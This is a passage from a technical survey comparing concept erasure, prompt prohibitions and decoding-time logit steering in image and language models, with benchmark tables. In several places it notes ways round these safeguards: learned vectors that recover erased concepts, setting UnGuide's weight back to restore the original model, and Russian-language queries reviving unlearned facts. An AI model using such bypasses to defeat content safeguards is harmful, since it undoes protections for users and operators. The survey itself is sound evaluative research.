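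| Target | β | DUO alone | + SLD | + SAFREE | + SLD, learned vector | + SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Nudity | 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 99.0 | 95.8 |
| Nudity | 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
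| Violence | 1,000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 94.7 |
| Violence | 2,000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 83.3 |

At β = 500, adding SAFREE lowered the nudity defence from 92.6% to 84.2%, a difference of eight images. On the most lightly erased model, however, SLD raised the violence defence from 18.7% to 58.0%, so the word "ineffective" in the paper's title is too strong. Written negative prompts helped a good deal against violence when erasure was light, but had little effect or did some harm when it was heavy. This supports the explanation that erasure weakens the model's response to the words, although a lightly erased model also has more room to improve. Written prompts never helped much against nudity.

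The last two columns show the remedy that Shin and colleagues propose. They fit a new text vector to a collection of harmful pictures, so that it makes the erased model produce the concept again, and then use that vector instead of the written negative prompt. Attackers fit vectors in the same way to recover erased concepts. The process takes about 15 minutes per model and improved the defence at every setting in the table. A vector learned on one of the erased models also worked on the others and still produced a harmful image in the original model, so erasure had evidently left this part of the model's response to text largely in place.

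The learned vector changes images more than the written prompts do. Shin and colleagues measure preservation as 1 minus the perceptual distance from the original model's images, so a higher score means less change. For violence at β = 500, replacing the written prompts with the vector lowered preservation from 0.64 to 0.42 with SLD and from 0.60 to 0.41 with SAFREE. The drop was smaller on the most lightly erased model, from 0.83 to 0.79 with SLD and from 0.75 to 0.71 with SAFREE.

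Light erasure combined with a learned vector can still give a better trade-off between defence and preservation than heavy erasure alone. DUO's best defence against violence was 75.3%, with a preservation of 0.63. Conversely, DUO at β = 2,000 combined with SLD using a learned vector reached 76.0%, with a preservation of 0.79. The results for nudity were almost the same, with a defence of 92.6% and a preservation of 0.70 for DUO alone, and 93.7% and 0.71 for the combination.

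#### UnGuide

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, designed the erasure and the steering together. They train a detachable low-rank adapter towards

e(x,m) − k(e(x,c) − e(x,m))

which is ESD's target with a replacement concept m, such as "forest" for "cat", instead of the empty prompt. At each denoising step, UnGuide then runs the model both without and with the adapter. If ê and ê′ are the two guided predictions, the sampler uses

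wê + (1 − w)ê′

For a prompt that seems to involve the target, w is −1 and the result is ê′ − (ê − ê′). This is again negative guidance, but the subtracted direction comes from comparing two models instead of two prompts. For other prompts in the object tests, w is 2, which moves the image away from the adapter's prediction and removes the adapter's side effects.

For each prompt, a test called a gate chooses which of these values to use for steering. It partly denoises several images for the prompt and measures how much the two models' noise predictions differ. If the average difference is larger than it is for an empty prompt, the gate classifies the prompt as a request for the target.

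Averaged over ten classes of objects and animals, the erased class appeared in 6.5% of images when the prompt named it, compared with 98.6% for the unmodified model, and in 7.7% when the prompt used a synonym, compared with 83.6%. Accuracy on the other classes was almost unchanged at 98.65%, whereas ESD-u reduced it to 86.8%. On the 4,703 prompts used to test ESD, a detector counted 31 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for the unmodified model. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 31.34 to 29.61. The gate was supposed to select the original model's prediction for harmless prompts in that test, so it presumably misclassified some of them.

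Errors in the other direction matter more for a safeguard. If a prompt leads to the target but barely affects the adapter, the gate sets w to 2 and cancels whatever protection the adapter gave. Synonyms such as "feline" are only a mild test of this. UnGuide also needs four network passes per denoising step instead of the usual two, in addition to the trial images for the gate. Because it must keep the original weights, anyone with the files can set w to 1 and get the original model back.

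## Telling a language model not to mention something

The simplest way to steer a language model is to put a prohibition in its prompt. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often since GPT-5.1. Willison (2026) quotes the Codex instructions: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), OpenAI also removed a training reward that had accidentally favoured creature metaphors and filtered creature words from the training data.

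An instruction not to mention something has to name or describe it. So does an image model's negative prompt, but the image sampler processes the unwanted concept separately and subtracts it. A language model processes "never talk about goblins" in the same context as everything else, and its architecture has no built-in step that subtracts "goblins". The word "goblins" may make the model more likely to mention them while "never" makes it less likely, and the model has to learn in training how to combine the two effects.

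Early language models often handled negation badly. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) reports that some models gave unwanted words a higher probability when the prompt prohibited them. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), larger models in the GPT-Neo family were less sensitive to negation than the smallest one.

### How far a prohibition lowers the probability

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effect of forbidding a word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as a request for the chemical symbol for gold. P₀ is the probability that the model gives the expected word, counting different capitalisations, and P₁ is the same probability when the prompt also includes "Do not use the word" followed by that word. Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition in place.

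| P₀ | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 43.9% |

The prohibition clearly suppresses the words in the last row, which would otherwise appear at least 80% of the time. The softmax function accounts for part of the pattern. Suppose a prohibition always lowers the forbidden word's logit by 3. A word with a probability of 95% then falls to about 49%, and one with a probability of 20% falls to about 1%. But the 5.4% in the first row is higher than a constant reduction of 3 would produce, so for some prompts the prohibition must have a much weaker effect or even raise the word's probability.

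For prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the probability fell by 0.90 on average when the model's top answer complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a forbidden word can only be the top answer if P₁ is still high. The first version of the paper gave very different figures, 22.8 and 5.2 percentage points over all prompts. Rana has since corrected several errors, including one in the calculation of P₀, and rerun every experiment.

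The correction also changed the explanation. The first version attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, meaning that naming the word activated it, because in those cases the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not". Rana later found the same attention pattern in 92.6% of successes, compared with 89.6% of failures, so it can't explain the failures. A more direct sign of priming, P₁ exceeding P₀, appeared in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. In another 39.9% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. It made little difference in the remaining failures.

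Priming therefore occurs in this model but explains a minority of failures. It is the typical failure when P₀ is low. This is almost unavoidable, because an unlikely word can hardly become the top answer unless something raises its probability.

The difference between success and failure appears in the model's late layers. For prompts with high P₀, the feed-forward part of the last layer, which transforms each token's vector separately, added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the prohibition, these contributions were nearly the same for both groups of prompts. Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, such as "any cities" instead of "Paris", but hasn't tested this.

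### Rebound after a prohibition

People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They built 5,000 prompts that set a topic, forbid a word and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. One prompt asks for text about farm animals and forbids "sheep". The filler is either on the topic (semantic), grammatical but with almost no content (syntactic), or a restatement of the surrounding text (repetition).

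The models didn't write anything in this test. The researchers recorded the probability p that the next token after the filler would be the forbidden word, and computed

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(ℓ) − b

where ℓ is the relative length of the filler and b is the average of log₂ p for the longest 5% of fillers. A difference of one bit means that the probability has doubled. If the word has a probability of 0.8% straight after the prohibition and 0.1% after the longest filler, Δ is 3.

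Eight models showed a clear increase by this measure, and GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. Semantic filler generally gave the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the increase averaged over all lengths was 2.83 bits with semantic filler and 0.31 with repetition. Qwen3-14B was an exception, with 2.33 bits for semantic filler and 2.35 for repetition. A later version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* reports the same main findings for nine models.

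The baseline makes these results hard to interpret as rebound. It comes from the same prompt with longer filler, not from a prompt without the prohibition. A positive Δ shows that a word is more likely soon after the prompt mentions it than a thousand tokens later, which could also happen if the prompt had mentioned sheep approvingly. Semantic filler about cows and pigs may also make "sheep" a natural next word whether or not the prompt forbids it. Mann and colleagues created matching prompts without the prohibition, but their main results use the longer-filler baseline.

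The paper's abstract says rebound intensifies with longer filler, but its detailed results show the opposite. In nearly every case, the effect halved within the first quarter of the length range. Rana's comparison of P₀ and P₁ is better evidence that a prohibition can backfire, although it covers only one model.

### Concepts that stay encoded

A model might obey a prohibition and still represent the forbidden concept internally. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a model's activations. A probe computes

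f(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

from an activation vector h, where w and b are numbers learned from examples with and without the concept. They compared prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to include a concept, prompts that forbade it, and prompts that left it out. There were 17 concepts, including white bears, weapons and passwords.

Averaged over all tokens in the prompt, the probe's score was up to 0.63 higher with a prohibition than without any mention of the concept, which is unsurprising because the average includes the forbidden word itself. At the last token alone, the difference peaked at 0.28 in the third layer and faded in deeper layers. Prohibitions that described the concept without naming it also raised the scores, but a description still conveys the concept. In general, the scores were highest when the prompt requested the concept, lower when it prohibited the concept and lowest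 when it didn't mention the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore don't claim full ironic rebound, which would require the prohibition to score highest.

The forbidden concept had little effect on the written text. The model named the concept in 48.3% of replies when asked to include it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may be misleading, because the researchers say they excluded replies that broke the prohibition from their analyses of suppression. The remaining replies were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that didn't mention it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. Some of this closeness may be desirable, since models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care.

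A cleaner test measures activations only while the model writes its reply. In *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, researchers asked 14 open models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a given word. The word's representation was clearly above the baseline when the models were told to think about the word, and near the baseline, though often slightly above it, when they were told not to. The gap between the two instructions showed no clear trend with model size, which went up to 235 billion parameters. So "don't think about X" doesn't seem to keep X strongly active throughout a reply.

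### Negated questions and statements

Language models also have trouble with negation outside prohibitions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. When negation works, certain attention heads and neurons suppress the original answer and promote a common alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". Suppressing one answer thus tends to produce a close substitute, much as some image models with an erased concept draw a related object instead.

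*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) helps explain the failures. Most of the models it covers answer positive prompts almost perfectly but do much worse on negated ones. Negation consistently moves the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction, but often too little to change which answer comes first, as in many of Rana's failures.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a revision of *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tests whether models agree with moral statements, not whether they obey instructions. Elkins and Chun asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something in 14 moral dilemmas. Four small open models apparently endorsed the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". This measure counts disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as support for robbery,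 although a model may disagree with both statements.

Human coders found that 38% of these apparent endorsements weren't genuine. By their count, endorsement across all models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The answers are still unstable, but they are only weak evidence that a model told not to do something will treat the instruction as permission.

### Training models to obey prohibitions

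Developers can train a model to follow prohibitions in general, without choosing the forbidden subject in advance. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, using 162,000 synthetic conversations that each ended with a chatbot mentioning a forbidden subject. A language model criticised this last reply and rewrote it to discuss a permitted alternative, so the two replies differed mainly in whether they obeyed the prohibition.

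Direct Principle Feedback trains on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log s(β[log(p′(r|x)/p(r|x)) − log(p′(o|x)/p(o|x))])

Here x is the conversation with its instruction, r is the revised reply, and o is the original. The model being trained assigns probability p′, and a frozen copy of the starting model assigns p. The function s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised reply becomes more likely relative to the original, and β controls how far the model can move from the starting model.

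The test conversations tended to lead to a forbidden subject that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows how often each model mentioned it, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | No prohibition | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
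| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Telling either OpenHermes model not to mention a subject had no useful effect until Castricato and colleagues trained the model to comply. The trained models still mentioned the subject as often as before when the prompt allowed it, so changing the weights made steering more effective without erasing anything. The researchers didn't test prohibitions on several subjects at once or on a whole category.

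Newer models follow instructions much better. In *LIFT* (2026), every frontier model tested came close to a perfect score on rules about content, though this category doesn't separate prohibitions from other rules. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, got worse as the number of rules increased, while rules elsewhere in a document only mildly affected GPT-5.5. *DUET* (2026) presents a training method for prohibitions in business settings. Its benchmark checks whether a model refuses forbidden requests, including paraphrased ones, and still answers legitimate questions about the same business.

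### Prompts as a baseline for unlearning

If a prompt can keep a subject out of a model's replies, an unlearning method that takes more compute should do better than the prompt. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on three benchmarks in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*.

In the first test, the researchers told models to answer as if they had never known about Harry Potter, then scored their familiarity with the books on 300 questions. The prompt halved Llama-2-7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. With the prompt alone, the larger Llama-2-13B scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama model, mostly by refusing to answer. The prompt worked better on models that were better at following instructions.

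The prompt also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common-sense reasoning, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning the model for 120 steps instead lowered it to 55.7%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the prompt evidently disrupted how the model handled the questions. The model's scores on two other tests barely changed.

On TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, the prompt didn't change the model's answers at all, so the researchers added a separate filter that checked each answer for the authors' names. With two authors to forget, GPT-4 as the filter blocked 95% of the relevant answers and correctly let through 99.8% of the others. A plain keyword search scored 100% on both measures, but this mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since nearly every TOFU question names its author.

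For WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, the prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone create a weapon. A second version ran each question through a filter and, only if the question was flagged, instructed the model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares both versions with two methods that change the weights: SSD, which weakens selected weights, and RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

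| Method | WMDP biology ↓ | WMDP cybersecurity ↓ | WMDP chemistry ↓ | MMLU ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter and prompt | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The gated prompt roughly matched SSD on hazardous questions and preserved far more general knowledge. RMU did much better on biology and cybersecurity, where its scores were close to chance. But a low score means something different for a prompt. A model that perfectly followed an instruction to answer incorrectly would score 0%, well below chance, and it could do so only by using the knowledge that a low score is supposed to show it has lost.

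Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and filters leave the training data's influence in the weights. They assume that users can only send ordinary questions to a hosted model and won't try to break its instructions. Under that assumption only the outputs matter, and existing benchmarks mostly measured outputs. They also note that other researchers had recovered content from models fine-tuned to forget it, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the content is gone either.

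In-context unlearning uses examples in the prompt instead of an instruction. In *In-Context Unlearning* (2023), Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju studied text classification. To counteract a training example, they put it in the prompt with its label reversed, so a positive review is labeled negative. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this work tests classification rather than knowledge, and that teaching a model to give wrong outputs isn't the same as making it forget.

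Using prompts to handle many deletion requests also requires a list of what to forget. In its comparison with earlier filters, *ICCU* (2026) puts the name of every author to be forgotten into a single prompt. A weak filter can perform worse as the list grows. When Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the filter, the share of permitted questions answered correctly fell from 75.3% with two forgotten authors to 21.2% with twenty. If the people to be forgotten were real, the operator would also have to keep their names, much as a Spiderman filter needs pictures of him.

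## Lowering the probability of unwanted words during generation

In decoding-time control, an operator adds a step to generation in which a second signal raises or lowers the model's logits before the system draws each token. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about Harry Potter and gives "Hogwarts", "school" and "home" logits of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting a concept signal of 2.5 from the "Hogwarts" logit changes them to 14%, 63% and 23%.

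The protection depends entirely on the signal. If a reworded prompt weakens the signal to 0.5 and the model's own logits stay the same, the probability of "Hogwarts" returns to 55%. The main design question is therefore where to get a signal that is strong whenever the concept is about to appear and close to zero otherwise.

### From classifiers to expert models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers generation with a small classifier, much as classifier guidance does for images. The classifier estimates p(a|x), the probability that text x has property a. Before each token, PPLM computes which change to the model's stored attention keys and values would raise p(a|x), makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this 3 to 10 times. PPLM is an early relative of activation steering because it changes the logits only indirectly,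 through these keys and values. To avoid toxic text, it changes them in the direction that lowers a toxicity classifier's estimate.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids the repeated gradient steps that make PPLM slow by replacing the classifier with a small language model that can write in either a wanted or an unwanted class. For each possible next token, GeDi compares the small model's predictions under the two classes and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text would belong to the wanted class if that token were added. It raises this probability to a chosen power and multiplies the main model's token probability by the result. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 without steering.

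Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classification step and combined the logits directly:

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

The logits z come from the main model, z⁺ from an "expert" trained on wanted text, and z⁻ from an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. Because logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, adding α(z⁺ − z⁻) to z multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, before renormalization. The system considers only tokens to which the main model already assigns high probability, so steering can't promote nonsense from the rest of the vocabulary.

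Without a separate expert, the main model can take its place, and the formula becomes

(1 + α)z − αz⁻

This DExperts formula has the same form as negative prompting in an image model. The usual image formula can be rearranged as w·e(x,c) − (w − 1)·e(x,n), which matches it when w = 1 + α. However, an image model makes both predictions from two prompts, while DExperts needs a second model trained on the unwanted text.

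The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on harmless prompts. The middle column gives the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation ↓ | Perplexity ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 |
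| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert improves both measures, probably because subtracting two similar models cancels what they have in common, such as the style of online comments. The expert matters even more when the aim is to produce the opposite of the unwanted text. On prompts that always led to negative text, DExperts made 36% of continuations positive with both the expert and the anti-expert, but only 4% with the anti-expert alone.

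The expert models can be small and quick to train. Training on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one GPU, reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and cut the toxic share from 51.5% to 11.1%.

### Training the adjusted predictions into the weights

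Researchers soon used similar arithmetic for unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted to know what Llama-2-7B would predict if it had never seen the Harry Potter books. Training a model to know less about the books is hard, but training it to know more is easy. They therefore trained a "reinforced" copy further on the books and moved the original predictions the opposite way:

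v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

The logits v_baseline come from the original model. The formula lowers a token's logit only if the extra training raised it.

This signal fails when the original model is most certain. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model already gives almost all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so further training barely raises it and there is little to subtract. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 make a dictionary that replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy". They used the original model's predictions on the translated text as the baseline, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting generic predictions for the untranslated text.

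After 120 steps of fine-tuning, the model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Thaker and colleagues later compared this fine-tuned model with a simple prompt.

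Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the dictionary, the logit formula was completely ineffective on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's friends. The dictionary alone could achieve the same familiarity score, but it lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test, to 61%, compared with 66% for the full method.

Eldan and Russinovich also found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that after unlearning seemed to have succeeded, asking about Harry Potter in Russian easily brought back the facts.

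*UNDIAL* (2024) uses a simpler training target. It subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of each token to be forgotten and trains the model to match its own adjusted predictions. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite end point. But *Unilogit* (2025) argues that targets computed only from the original model can't be closer to a retrained model's predictions than the original model's predictions are. Lowering the right answer's logit doesn't determine which other answers should replace it.

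### Subtracting an assistant model

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, left the original weights alone and did the subtraction during generation. Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), trains an assistant model to reproduce the forget set and to give every token the same probability on other text. The steered logits are

l − α · l_assistant

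If the assistant's logits are all equal, subtracting them changes nothing, so ordinary questions should get their usual answers. Training the assistant also avoids the runaway damage that gradient ascent can cause. In one example, gradient ascent against facts about Isaac Newton eventually made a model output "Christmas" repeatedly in reply to every question, including one about Aristotle. ULD still answered the Aristotle question correctly, but it answered that Newton was a fictional character, which shows that subtraction can make the true answer unlikely without making the model respond that it doesn't know.

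ULD's assistant model reuses the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers and trains only a small adapter. Ji and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU, where the task was to forget 10% of the invented authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. ULD scored 0.48 with no loss of general usefulness. The best method that changed the model's weights scored 0.29 and reduced the model's usefulness by about 15%.

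These results depended on training the assistant with paraphrases of the forget set, which raised forget quality from 0.0000001 to 0.51. The improvement fits the "Hogwarts" example, in which steering fails if the signal is strong for only one wording. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that suitable paraphrases may be hard to produce for other datasets.

#### When subtraction equals retraining

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, used two assistants and worked out when the subtraction would give the right answer. Let P be the original model and Q the model retrained without the forget set. Let p and q be smaller models trained with and without that set. The steered prediction is

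log P − α(log p − log q)

If p and q were identical to P and Q, α = 1 would give log Q exactly. Smaller models also work if their difference is proportional to the large models' difference for every token. For example, if the small models' difference is half as large, α = 2 recovers Q.

Exact proportionality is unlikely, and nobody can check it without Q. Still, the approach worked well on MUSE News, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget BBC articles. On questions about the articles, the steered model scored 36.4, close to the retrained model's 38.1. Gradient ascent scored zero on these questions and on those it should still have answered. Suriyakumar and colleagues also steered Llama-2-70B with 13-billion-parameter assistant models, on hardware without enough memory for the stronger fine-tuning methods.

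Obtaining q is difficult. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the benchmark's Harry Potter task because they had no small model that had never seen the books and would have had to train one from scratch. A model already treated with another unlearning method can stand in for q, but this helped only when that method already worked fairly well.

### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same two small models in two ways. Linear steering adds their logit difference to the large model's logits:

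ℓ_P + α(ℓ_q − ℓ_p)

Rank steering instead finds the k tokens that p favours most strongly over q and rules them out. In the "Hogwarts" example with k = 1, it would leave "school" at 73% and "home" at 27%. A reworded prompt that weakened the signal to 0.5 wouldn't change this, as long as "Hogwarts" still ranked first. The drawback is that rank steering removes k tokens even when the prompt is unrelated to the forget set, because some tokens always rank first.

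In the TOFU test, the large model was Llama-3.1-8B and the two small ones had about a billion parameters each. The forgetting column measures how little of the forget set the model reproduces. Privacy measures how hard it is to tell that the model was trained on that set, and falls if unlearning goes too far or not far enough. Utility is relative to the original model, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is a gentler form of gradient ascent.

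| Method | Forgetting ↑ | Privacy ↑ | Utility ↑ | Overall ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Linear steering, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Rank steering, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Distilled linear steering | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
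| UNDIAL | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Harry Potter method | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Linear steering comes very close to the retrained model on every measure. NPO and RMU, which change the weights, make the model forget roughly as much but damage it more. ULD does far worse here than in Ji and colleagues' own tests, which used a different model and measures, so rankings of these methods probably depend a lot on the test setup.

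Rank steering gets a higher overall score than the retrained model because it suppresses the forget set more than retraining does. The extra suppression helps keep something out of the output, but it is an error if the aim is to imitate a model that was never trained on the data. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants to test a trading strategy as if the 2008 financial crisis had not happened yet. If forecasters at the time gave a recession a 20% chance, a model that has unlearned too much would put the chance below 20%.

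TOFU suits the method unusually well because a small model that was not trained on its fictitious authors is readily available. Such a model wouldn't be readily available for virology or Harry Potter. The strength α also has to be tuned, since the privacy score was 0.53 at α = 1.0, 0.95 at 1.5, and 0.73 at 2.0. An operator would have difficulty finding this peak without a retrained model for comparison.

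Small models from other families were a poor substitute for matching ones. With auxiliaries from OLMo, Gemma or Qwen, the overall TOFU score was between 0.44 and 0.59. Merchant and Levy describe these results as close to those with matching models. That seems generous for TOFU, where NPO and RMU did better.

The method was also less effective at preventing word-for-word copying of news articles, where simple filters can do very well. Merchant and Levy tried replacing p and q with trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it and add almost no computation. These worked surprisingly well on some of the news tests but failed almost completely on TOFU, because they can detect a particular passage but not a subject.

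The formulas apply to any model that samples from a probability distribution, so Merchant and Levy also tried them on an autoregressive image generator. They randomly divided dog breeds into a forget set and a retain set. An AI judge's average confidence that the requested forget-set breed was in the picture fell from 97% to 20% with α = 1 and to 1% with α = 5. Its average confidence for retain-set breeds stayed at 96%. However, the α = 5 images of forgotten breeds were judged better than unsteered ones in only 31% of quality comparisons.

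*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) continues this line of work with EASE, which uses one assistant for deletion and another to compensate for the damage this causes. EASE corrects only the tokens that the original model ranks highest.

#### Running cost and distillation

If the large model has N parameters and each small one has n, steering increases computation by about 2n/N. For an 8-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, this is 25%. Users hardly notice the delay if the small models run in parallel on separate chips. Merchant and Levy usually measured a slowdown of less than 0.1% with this setup. The operator still has to keep all three models in memory, a drawback that *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes for contrastive decoding in general.

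Distillation removes the running cost. The steered system acts as a teacher, and a copy of the large model trains on the forget set until its predictions match the teacher's. By Merchant and Levy's estimate, this becomes cheaper than steering once the number of tokens processed in use exceeds

e·d·(3N/2n + 1)

where d is the number of tokens in the forget set and e is the number of passes over it. With the models above, a forget set of a million tokens and ten passes, the break-even point is 130 million tokens. A research group testing one trading strategy might never reach it, but a popular chatbot would pass it quickly.

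The distilled model scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, lower than linear steering but higher than all the earlier unlearning methods in the comparison. It also matched the retrained model in a test that sampled many answers to each question to see whether any revealed the forgotten facts.

### How sharp the line is between steering and unlearning

Distillation makes it hard to treat steering and unlearning as different kinds of method. Before distillation, three models compute the adjusted prediction together, and the original weights stay unchanged. After distillation, one model with new weights computes nearly the same prediction alone, much as ESD stores negative guidance in an image model. Researchers already disagree about how to classify the Harry Potter method. Qiu and colleagues list it under fine-tuning, while *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*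 (2026) lists it with ULD as decoding-based and states that such methods don't truly remove the information.

Merchant and Levy argue that changing the weights is often unnecessary and can harm the model more than steering does. Their results support this for outputs on the benchmarks they used. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) objects that methods like ULD and UCD never produce unlearned weights, so the weights give an auditor no evidence of deletion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise classes these methods as behavioural suppression.

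Distillation gives the auditor new weights, but it isn't clear what the auditor could conclude from them. Merchant and Levy calculated which layers the distillation loss would change most and found that the change would peak in the middle of the network, where earlier research often located factual associations. They conclude that distillation does more than patch the final layers. This is a reasonable inference about where training acts, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone.

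For personal data, steering has the same problem as a filter that needs pictures of Spiderman. The operator must keep p, which has learned the data that someone wants deleted, for as long as the steering is in use. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their method as permanent deletion. After distillation, the operator can at least delete p and the original model. For personal data, this is a better reason to distil than the saving in computation.

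## Steering a language model's activations compared with training it to forget

Activation steering changes the vectors that one layer passes to the next, so all later layers work from altered inputs, whereas methods that adjust the logits act after the network has computed its answer. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If so, moving an activation along that direction should strengthen or weaken the concept and leave everything else roughly unchanged.

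Training can shift a model's activations in the same way as steering. A developer can change the weights until the model computes the shifted activations by itself whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. This allows an unusually close comparison between steering and unlearning, but the published comparisons disagree about which works.

### Finding a direction and moving along it

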